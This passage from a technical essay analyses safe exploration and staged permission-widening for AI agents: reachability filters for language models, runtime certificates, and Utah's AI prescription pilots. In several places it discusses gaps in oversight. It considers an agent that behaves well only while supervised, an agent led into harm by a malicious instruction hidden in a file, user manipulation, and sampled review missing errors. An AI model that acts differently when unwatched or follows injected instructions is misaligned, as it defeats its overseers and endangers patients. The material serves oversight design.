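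*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) studied the same trade-off with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a small population of settings, combine and slightly alter them, and retain the best results. One version ignored safety, and another used a simple filter that rejected a new setting if the nearest one already tried had been unsafe. The paper compared both with four methods based on Gaussian processes, including SafeOpt.

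One of their test functions has two settings and four peaks. With the stricter safety threshold, 75% of the settings are unsafe and each peak is in its own safe region. The results of 20 runs, each with 100 trials, depended heavily on the location of the seeds:

- With all the seeds around one isolated peak, no method escaped to another region.
- With seeds around two peaks, the evolutionary algorithms could reach the highest peak, which was in a third region, but tried unsafe settings on the way. None of the Gaussian process methods got there.

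The second result probably depends heavily on the test function. The two seeded peaks are near (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and the highest is near (−2.9, −2.9). An evolutionary algorithm can therefore jump almost directly to the highest peak by combining the first number from one seed with the second from the other. Few real machines will have peaks arranged this way, so evolutionary search may need more unsafe trials elsewhere.

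Kim and colleagues also tested the methods with each run ending at its first unsafe trial. On the function with four peaks, the filtered evolutionary algorithm then lost its advantage and did very badly, because its first violation usually came early. A version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant became one of the two best methods, though it tended to settle on a lower peak.

Whether it is acceptable to search for a separate safe region by trying settings at random depends on how much harm a violation does. If a quarter of the untried settings are safe, a random search causes an average of three violations before it finds a safe one. If each violation breaks a $500 part, the search costs an average of $1,500. A setting that earns an extra $5 a day would repay this in 300 days, although the first safe setting found may not be that good. If a violation could injure someone, no financial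 gain would justify the search.

If operators limit the probability of a violation, a method with no evidence about the separate region will hardly ever leave the first one. To get both a low risk and a good chance of reaching the separate region, they need one of the other methods, each of which depends on an assumption they can't fully check with data from the first region.

| Method | Added assumption | What it can reach | What happens if the assumption is false |
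|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (Li and colleagues) | The related system resembles the new one in the far region as well as the near one | Regions where the related system has suitable data | The model may certify unsafe settings in the far region |
| GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues) and GoSafeOpt (Sukhija and colleagues) | Operators can monitor the state, and a backup can always take over in time | Settings whose runs stay where backups work | The backup takes over too late or fails to prevent a violation |
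| Second seed | The expert is right about at least one setting in the far region | Whatever stepwise expansion can reach from that setting | The first trial there may violate the constraint |
| SABRE (Bennett and colleagues) | The oracle's answers are correct, and the true safety rule is among the candidates | Nearly the best of all safe policies | The algorithm may permit unsafe actions |
| Search that allows violations (Kim and colleagues) | Operators can afford the failures | Possibly any region, but with no guarantee | The losses may be unacceptable, and the search may still find nothing |

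## Reachable sets for language models

Every system discussed so far has had measurable settings or states, such as a payment limit or a distance from a wall. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an agent built on one can also call tools that delete files or send emails. Applying the theory to such a system requires first defining its states, actions and constraint.

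### Translating the terms

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) proposes a way to apply reachable sets to language models. The state includes the conversation so far, the model's internal representations and the condition of its tools. An action can be a token, a tool call or a whole plan. The next state also depends on how the user and the outside world respond, and an action is admissible only if the next state is safe however they respond.

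Under this definition, a moderation filter that classifies finished replies can detect violations but not prevent them. Prevention requires a rule that removes inadmissible actions before the system takes them. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that nobody fully knows the dynamics or the safe set, and they claim no formal guarantee for their framework.

The constraint can apply to the text itself or to its consequences. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, chose consequences.

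| | Car and wall | Text generator | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Internal representation of the text so far | Web page, cart and earlier steps |
| Action | Change speed | Adjust the representation before the next token | Add or remove an item |
| Constraint | Don't go through the wall | Don't write offensive text | Stay within budget at checkout |
| Margin | Distance | 0.5 minus a classifier's probability of offence | Budget minus cart total |

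Like the car, the shopping agent can reach a point where failure is unavoidable but hasn't happened yet. Suppose its budget is $50 and its cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20, $15, $10, $10 and $10. With three removals left before checkout, it can take out the three most expensive items and finish at $45. With two left, the lowest total it can reach is $65, which is over budget.

### Checking the assumptions

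Stepwise expansion requires a meaningful measure of distance, a known bound on how much safety can change over that distance, and a safety margin that operators can measure. If the system has to keep exploring, it must also be able to return to states known to be safe.

A language model represents text as lists of numbers called embeddings, and the distance between two embeddings can be calculated. But texts with similar embeddings may not have similar consequences. For example, the commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single word.

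A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change relative to a change in its input. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), standard self-attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, and the bounds for limited inputs grow with the length of the text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) plays down this problem because the inputs a model receives in practice are finite and therefore bounded.

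A finite bound can still be useless. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) calculates bounds layer by layer, multiplying them when one operation follows another. If each of 24 layers could at most double a difference between inputs, the bound for the whole model would be a factor of about 17 million. Training can enforce a smaller bound, but that only limits how fast the model's scores for the next token change. A tiny change in scores can still change which token scores highest, and one different token in a tool call can make the call delete the wrong folder.

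When the limit is on a cart total, a program can calculate the margin exactly. For offensive text, a classifier has to estimate the margin, and nobody knows the largest error it can make on new text. The basic rule for certifying a step requires knowing that error.

Generated text only accumulates, so if the state includes the whole text, the rule requiring a way back to earlier states would forbid every token. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates an agent's context from the state of the outside world. Operators can always roll back the context by cutting off the end, but this doesn't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

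The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few agent systems can roll back anything, and fewer still can undo outside effects such as payments. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 agent tools by reversibility. Their experiments with files, databases and browsers showed that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. A return test would therefore have to treat backups and later edits as part of the state.

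Viability is easier to satisfy for text than for driving, where an agent can't make the car safe just by ceasing to act. A language model can stop after any token, so if an unfinished reply is harmless, every state that hasn't already failed is viable. The viability kernel then adds nothing to the constraint, and it is more useful to predict what the model will write if nobody intervenes.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) defines a viability kernel for AI agents, but in practice it estimates the time left before a violation from a single score, which it assumes changes roughly linearly. This could catch gradual drift but would probably miss an invoice agent that is one click away from an irrevocable contract.

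### Predicting offensive text before it appears

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied reachability to text generation. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, which here means the states from which the model will produce offensive text within a fixed number of tokens. It works as follows:

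1. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, and the failure set contains the embeddings of text whose margin is zero or less.
2. The state is the embedding of the latest token at the model's 20th layer. The model always picks the most likely next token, which removes randomness.
3. Each model answers prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content, and the researchers record the embedding and the margin after every token.
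4. A small neural network learns to predict, from one embedding, the lowest margin in the rest of the reply. The tube consists of the states where this value is zero or less.
5. During generation, the network checks each new embedding. If the value is above a threshold, the model continues undisturbed. Otherwise, the method samples random changes to the embedding within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest predicted value.

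The network learns from the rule

V(z_t) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})},

where z_t is the embedding at token t, ℓ is the margin and γ is 0.99. If the margins over a four-token reply are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the value at the first token is about −0.19, so the reply counts as unsafe from the start. A simpler version of the method learns only the final margin, 0.1, and would call the same reply safe.

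The factor γ also limits how far ahead the rule can warn. If the margin stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.2, the value is negative only in the 40 tokens before the drop.

This rule has no maximum over actions, unlike the formula for the viability kernel. Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which no intervention can prevent failure, but the function they train describes a model without steering. The harmful completions they call "inevitable" are therefore inevitable only without intervention, and steering can still prevent some of them.

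#### Results

The researchers tested five open models on the BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety datasets. They compared BRT-Align with SAP, which encloses safe embeddings in a flat-sided region, and RE-Control, which learns a value function as BRT-Align does.

On Llama2-7b, BRT-Align correctly classified 98% of offensive replies and 75% of acceptable ones. SAP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. Karnik and Bansal report that BRT-Align's warnings came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. Only about a tenth of Llama2-7b's ordinary replies were offensive, so BRT-Align would raise about 98 correct alarms and 225 false ones per 1,000 replies.

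For steering, the first three columns below give the share of the prompts that originally led to an offensive reply that led to an acceptable one after steering. The last two give the share of acceptable replies over all prompts.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | All prompts, no steering | All prompts, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
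| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

BRT-Align clearly beat the other two methods and generated replies two to four times faster on average. But its replies were less relevant to the prompt, and some made little sense, such as an instruction to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The size of the changes it made to embeddings may be part of the reason. On Qwen2-1.5B, the method could move an embedding by up to 100 units, while the longest embedding the researchers measured was 80 units long. The network may therefore have been evaluating points unlike any in its training data.

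The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the results, so these figures measure how often BRT-Align produces text that this classifier accepts. The classifier checks for offensive language, so it might accept politely worded instructions for making a weapon. The researchers also chose the threshold and radius using the BeaverTails test set, which is one of the three they report results on. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also learns a safe region from labelled internal states and steers the model towards it, so it depends on its labels as well.

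### Latent safety filters

BRT-Align builds on robotics research, including *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025). The paper's latent safety filter has a world model, which learns from recordings to predict how camera images will change after each action. It also has a classifier that recognises failures and a Hamilton–Jacobi value function learned inside the world model. The filter replaces an action if the value of the predicted next state is too low. Because this value function does include a maximum over actions, it approximates the viability kernel.

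The researchers first used a simulated car, for which they could compute the exact answer. The filter kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible, and a version that knew the car's true position did so from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states that required one as unsafe.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. The filter cut violations from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. In one recorded failure, the value function predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

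A real robot arm then had to lift an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately poor controller spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The same filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the bags in its training data.

That training data included 150 deliberate spills. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so it needs examples of failure. Spilling sweets does little harm, but safe exploration is meant for cases where deliberate failures would be unacceptable. They also say that the filter has no formal assurances because its three learned parts can make errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses wrong predictions by the world model.

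Changing the constraint normally means training a new filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that also reads a written constraint, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. In simulated tasks with camera images, it reduced violations at a high price:

- When the robot had to move a block, collisions fell from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%.
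- When it had to wipe a table, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.
- When it had to stack three blocks, it picked them up in the required order in 80% of runs, compared with none without the filter.

In a separate test of the block-moving task, the collision rate was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with new ones. Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models whether images showed a failure. The model with the highest overall accuracy detected only 56.4% of failures, so the researchers trained their filter on exact distances from the simulator instead.

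Pandya and colleagues applied the same idea to language agents. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation, predicts whether an action will lead to failure and suggests a safer one. In simulated driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a filter that knew the true state. But it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy could not save the car. On a shopping task, it stayed within budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o. Training requires a constraint that doesn't change and a simulator that shows the consequences of mistakes.

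### From prediction to certified expansion

None of these steering methods and filters certifies that a system's permitted behaviour can be safely expanded. They use learned dynamics to predict what a learned classifier would label a failure, and the true safety margin may be smaller than the predicted value. Certification would require a justified inference from measurements inside the permitted set to a safe margin at a state or action outside it.

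*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to providing reachable sets for language models, and does so without using distance. It reduces an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access. For each type of tool call in each situation, the operators list every possible outcome, and logs show how often each one occurs. In this model, harm is permanent, and the agent can always halt safely by handing over to a human.

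Suppose there are n records for each of R combinations of situation and action, each with k possible outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the differences between the true and observed outcome probabilities then add up to no more than

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

for every combination. With two outcomes, 200 combinations and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.134 after 1,000 records each. The worse outcome could therefore be up to 6.7 percentage points more likely than the logs suggest. After 100,000 records, the figure is 0.67 points.

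The method calculates the highest probability of harm that these limits allow over a whole task, assuming the agent always makes the worst permitted choice. It then forbids actions until this probability is below a chosen threshold. Because the calculation assumes the worst choices, the certificate remains valid when the operators replace the language model.

The researchers ran seven controllers, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each in a simulated file system. None caused harm with the filter. Without it, one version of Qwen2.5-7B caused harm in 20.7% of episodes, always after reading a malicious instruction hidden in a file. That version's success rate was 55.3% with or without the filter.

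More logs can make it possible to certify a larger permitted set. In a test on a grid, filters computed from 12,000 logged runs forbade fewer actions than filters computed from 2,500. The true worst-case risk rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, still far below the 10% limit.

However, the method does not yet expand permitted behaviour step by step, because it has nothing like a Lipschitz constant to link the outcomes of one action to those of another. The filter will normally block an action that has no records if one of its listed outcomes is harmful, and an agent behind the filter can then never produce the records that might clear it. Those records must come from a person or an unfiltered agent that has already taken the action. Baheri and Wei also leave updating the filter during operation to future work.

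The guarantee also requires the yes-or-no facts to capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. A statistical test on the logs can detect an incomplete list of facts but can't prove that a list is complete. For the invoice agent, a list that records whether a supplier is known, but not whether its bank details have changed, could pass the test for years before the first fraud.

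## Widening the permissions of deployed AI agents in stages

Regulators and companies are already giving AI systems more freedom in stages, usually without a formal certificate. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians review its work in three stages. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's account of them:

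1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. If 500 patients arrive evenly over eight weeks, a systematic error could reach about 60 of them before a weekly review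 and about nine before a daily one.

The list of treatments stays the same throughout, but the system may at first only propose a prescription and may later issue one without a doctor. This expansion is easier than raising a payment limit, because in the first stage physicians judge the same kinds of cases that the system will later handle alone. The company with the invoice agent could likewise let the agent draft payments of up to $500, with an employee approving each one. It would then have a record of large payments before the agent could make any on its own.

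In the first stage, the count of adverse events reflects the AI and the physicians together, because a harmful prescription that a physician blocks never reaches a patient and so isn't counted. Only the agreement rate provides much evidence about the AI alone.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is

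p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

A hundred cases without serious harm are weak evidence of safety, because a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases without serious harm, or about 4,740 cases if one of them results in serious harm.

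A system can also easily pass or fail the 95% agreement test by luck. If physicians agree with it on 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% has an 18% chance of scoring at least 95 of 100, and one with a true rate of 96% has a 21% chance of falling short. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so it may be close enough to the threshold for luck to affect the result.

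Not every disagreement is harmful, and Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, rated its disagreements by medical risk. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious incident. Physicians were still authorising every request, so the lack of reported incidents again reflects the performance of the AI and its supervisors together. The office said it was too early for firm conclusions.

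Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) draws on data that Doctronic reported to the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January through September, or about a quarter at most. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The rate of such cases depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. It is 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, and over 2% if they reviewed only 600.

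The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the invoice agent makes 3,000 correct payments to 30 suppliers, and its errors come from misreading a particular supplier's invoice format. If it reads a format correctly once, it will do so every time, so the company has effectively run only 30 tests. For a new supplier, the relevant upper bound is the one on the share of formats the agent misreads, which is 9.5%.

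### Cases outside the record

A low overall failure rate can hide a group of people for whom the system always fails. Suppose one patient in 200 has a skin condition that looks like acne in photographs but gets worse with the treatment, and the AI never spots it. The overall failure rate is 0.5%. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include nobody with the condition, and an 8% chance that the first 500 include nobody with it. Even observing no failures in 500 patients, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the overall failure rate, is compatible with a 100% failure rate in this group.

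That group could at least have appeared in the pilot, but cases the pilot excludes have zero trials, so the upper bound on their failure rate is 100%. Nolla's system handles only topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. Ten thousand good prescriptions for creams would not be evidence about its prescriptions for pills, unless somebody could justify an assumption linking the two. Similarly, testing payments of $50 or less can't reveal a bug that appears only above $50.

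Doctronic's pilot partly addresses this problem by counting cases separately for each group of medicines. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. A good record with asthma inhalers therefore doesn't give the system more freedom with diabetes drugs. If physicians find no failures in a group's 1,250 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.24%.

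The drawback is that evidence comes in slowly. If the medicines were split into ten equal groups, the 2,317 requests from the first nine months would give each group about 232, and none would have finished its first stage. Narrower groups make the evidence more relevant but slower to collect. Even within a group, one medicine may need a check that another doesn't.

The system may be unable to detect some differences between cases. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, is on Doctronic's list, and using it safely requires blood tests. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic note that public materials don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results. If it doesn't, its record of the patient's state is incomplete, in the terms used for control systems. Two patients who gave the same answers to its questions could be in very different states, and the AI would have to treat them alike.

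#### A fixed ceiling

Utah limits the damage from unfamiliar cases by capping the permissions a system can gain through a good record. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and applies only to services in the company's written proposal. Every party must sign any change to the proposal. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and even completing all three stages perfectly would not permit it to prescribe pills.

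A ceiling limits the harm per failure, which failure rates don't measure. Suppose an agent's payments can't exceed $50 and it has made 500 payments without an error. With a failure rate of at most 0.6%, the expected loss is at most 30 cents per payment. Raising the ceiling to $500 while keeping the same bound on the loss would require a failure rate of at most 0.06%, which would take about 5,000 error-free payments to demonstrate. Those would have to include the larger payments that the new ceiling allows, so an employee would have to approve them, or the company would have to accept a larger possible loss while it collects the evidence.

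People set the ceiling by judging how much harm a failure could do. Nolla chose acne because it considers the condition low risk and well understood, which is plausible for topical treatments. It is harder to find a ceiling that limits the damage from a software agent with access to a company's files, since a single deletion can matter more than thousands of payments.

### Promotion one skill at a time

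Utah wrote its stages for particular companies. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a general scheme for professional work, in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent starts by only observing. A person can then let it write drafts in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews everything. At the next level, it submits drafts for use, but they need approval before they have any outside effect. At the highest level, it acts alone, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

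The system divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate in each, meaning the share of outputs that a person had to correct. After the sandbox, promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- If the operators have a validated tool for scoring quality, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
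- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Demotion is easier than promotion. It happens automatically if the correction rate rises above a separate threshold, or if the agent seems too uncertain about unfamiliar work. To regain its level, the agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again.

Suppose each window has 50 outputs and the promotion threshold is 5%. An agent with correction rates of 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% in successive windows passes both tests on the correction rate. An agent that has never needed a correction fails the first test because its rate can't fall below zero, so the rule, taken literally, would keep it in the sandbox forever. Requiring the rate to be either lower than before or already very low would fix this.

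The windows can also be too small. An agent whose true correction rate is 10%, twice the threshold, has about a 10% chance of passing both tests in any given window. If the system checks ten windows in a row, the agent has about a two in three chance of passing at least once. The person authorising the promotion might notice the earlier failures, but the formula does not account for this. Larger windows would help but would slow promotion.

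A correction rate also gives every correction equal weight, so fixing a comma counts as much as stopping a payment to a fraudster. An agent that makes one ruinous mistake in 50 outputs has a correction rate of 2% and would qualify under this threshold, while one that makes three typing errors in 50 would not. To judge safety, the operators would have to count serious errors separately and require many more cases.

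Weber and Taneja tested parts of their system, but not the promotion and demotion rules. They used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and one language model scored the output of another on six qualities. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930. The score for giving clear next steps fell to 0.770, well below that average, and the score for staying within safe bounds was 0.870. Switching to a method that combines several candidate answers restored the average to 0.957.

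The test supports tracking several qualities separately, because an average can hide a poor result on one of them. It gives no evidence that an agent promoted under these rules would behave well afterwards. The researchers present the experiment as an illustration and report no significance tests.

### Distance, margin and return

Staged permission schemes have counterparts to the distance, margin and way back of certified expansion, though these are usually weaker than in robotics.

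| Scheme | Distance | Margin | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla's pilot | None stated, but the kinds of cases stay the same | Agreement above 95%, with no serious adverse events | Escalation to a physician, or changes to the pilot |
| Weber and Taneja | None between skills, and an uncertainty score within a skill | Correction rate below a threshold | Automatic demotion |
| Osogami | One extra action | Risk below a limit | A human takes over after the last allowed action |

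Only Osogami's proposal, which lengthens the agent's unsupervised run by one action at a time, specifies the size of each step. But testing every sequence directly soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten possible actions has 1,000 sequences of three actions, so testing each one to the 1-in-1,000 standard would take about 3 million clean trials, and sequences of four would take 30 million. His scheme therefore depends on the assumption that similar sequences carry similar risks.

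Weber and Taneja avoid extrapolating between skills by making the agent start each skill from the beginning. This is sound, but the difficulty then lies in defining a skill. If "paying invoices" is one skill, an agent with a record of domestic payments would earn permission to pay foreign suppliers too, but if every supplier is a separate skill, the agent may never complete a window.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* estimates the time left before a violation, which is meant to show how soon a margin might run out. None of the schemes in the table shows this. If the invoice agent's margin was $120 last month and is $100 now, a linear projection has it running out in five months. That could prompt the company to act before a threshold is crossed. However, the estimate is a reason to remove permissions, not to grant new ones, because the score is based on what the agent does under its present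 permissions.

An agent's autonomy can be limited in a single case by handing that case to a person. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that Doctronic's AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for human review. In another Utah pilot, by Legion Health, the department says that signs of mania, suicidality or pregnancy trigger an immediate review. These rules fail if the warning sign isn't in the data the AI receives.

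Operators can return the whole system to its earlier level of supervision, but this doesn't undo anything the agent did in the meantime. It also requires enough people. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 100. Checking every one again would take ten times as many reviews, and a company with no spare physicians would have to turn patients away. People with acne can usually wait, but a patient about to run out of blood pressure medicine may not be able to, so stopping the system isn't automatically safe.

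### When the agent or its surroundings change

Deployed agents rarely meet SafeOpt's condition that the safety function stays the same over time. Developers replace the model, users find new uses for the agents, and suppliers change their bank details. Patients change too. Alan Smith, the physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that after six months he often finds that a patient's history or situation is different.

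The basic rule can account for changes over time if the operators know how fast the margin may change. The invoice agent has a margin of $120 at a limit of $50, and loses at most $2 of margin for each extra dollar on the limit. Suppose the margin could also fall by up to $10 a week as the business changes. Four weeks after the measurement, the company can only count on a margin of $80, so it can certify raising the limit by $40 to $90, down from the original maximum of $110. After 12 weeks the guaranteed margin is zero, and the company can no longer be sure that even the $50 limit is safe.

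A new measurement restarts the period for which the evidence is valid. Until then, the permitted set has to shrink along with the certified set, which can cut off a route back. In the six-room building, the robot could enter room C because D gave it a way back. If the evidence about D expires while the robot is in C, its return is no longer guaranteed. The robot would have to leave C before then or have another safe place to wait.

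Change also limits how much operators can learn from a clean record. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases a month, and its operators think evidence more than three months old no longer applies. They never have more than 300 relevant cases, so even a perfect record can't bring the upper bound on the failure rate below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 cases in three months, about ten times the volume. An agent that does rare but important work in a changing business may therefore never qualify for full autonomy on its record alone.

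Learning makes this harder in the Digital Apprentice, because the agent keeps changing after it earns a promotion. Each correction goes into a memory that influences later outputs, and after enough corrections the operators may retrain the model itself. Weber and Taneja reply that the memory can be reversed, that every update can be traced to its source, and that a quality test should reject updates that make the agent worse. This is reasonable for frequent errors, but detecting a rare, serious error would require thousands of test cases after every update, and a test of 50 prompts would probably miss it.

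Their scheme also separates three causes of an apparent decline. If the professional has changed how they work, the agent should observe them again. If the agent has got worse, the operators should roll it back and review it more often. If the standards have changed, the operators should rescore the old records under the new standards. A rollback in the first or third case would restore an agent trained for conditions that no longer exist.

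Sending the agent back to the first stage for each new model version is cautious, but it makes every upgrade laborious, even when the new model is safer. It takes less work to run both versions on the same incoming cases, let only the old one act, and have people examine the cases where they differ. If the versions agree on 98% of 3,000 cases, reviewers have to look at 60. This shows whether the new version is likely to introduce new errors on familiar work, though it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

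### Conduct under less supervision

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in a letter to Utah's AI office that human review in such pilots becomes occasional once physicians have checked an initial set of cases. One concern is that fewer reviews catch fewer errors. Another is that a system's good behaviour under close review may not reliably predict its behaviour without it.

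Two agents might each fail in one case in 1,000 while a person approves everything beforehand. When the approvals stop, the first might keep failing at that rate while the second starts failing in one case in 50. The second agent may have learned to recognise supervised situations, or the reviewers may have been resolving ambiguous requests before it saw them. No amount of evidence from the first stage can distinguish the two agents, because the level of supervision is part of the state and the operators have evidence from only one level.

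Widening an agent's permissions may also change who uses it. An outside security test of Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. A manipulator gains little by fooling the AI while a physician approves every request, but without that approval step the same trick might produce a prescription, so more people have a reason to try it.

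Nolla's second stage partly addresses this problem. The system acts alone, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Over 500 cases, an agent that fails once in 50 would be expected to fail ten times and would have almost no chance of a clean record. But about ten patients would receive a bad prescription before a physician reviewed their cases. Strict safe exploration forbids that trade-off, so the approach suits failures that are mild and reversible.

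The third stage changes the conditions again, because physicians review one case in ten instead of every case. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and begins to fail in 1% of them. Each of the ten failures has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so reviewers have a 35% chance of seeing none of them that month. They have about a 4% chance of missing them for three months running, and by then the failures would have affected 30 patients. Nolla also requires physicians to review every reported side effect, which should catch some failures sooner, but only those that somebody notices and reports.

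If reviewers choose a sample of cases at random after the agent has acted, the agent can't predict which cases they will examine. The failure rate in the sample is then a fair estimate of the rate in all cases at that level of supervision, whatever causes the failures. A sample the agent could predict, such as every tenth case or everything from Monday, would not guarantee a fair estimate.

Random sampling can't show what the agent would do if reviews became rarer. The operators can reduce that uncertainty by cutting the reviewed share gradually, say from 100% to 50%, 25% and then 10%, and watching whether the failure rate rises. Smaller steps help them notice a gradual change sooner, but they still have to assume that the agent will behave similarly at the next review rate, since it could behave well down to 10% and change abruptly at 5%.

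All of this assumes that reviewers catch the errors in the outputs they check. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. The ambiguity is worse at their highest level, because people rarely look at the outputs and errors in unread outputs go uncorrected. An automatic demotion based on the correction rate might therefore never happen.

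One recommendation is to plant errors from time to time among the outputs that reviewers check. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors and correct 4% of the agent's real outputs, the true error rate is probably nearer 8%. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure for kinds of mistake that nobody has anticipated.
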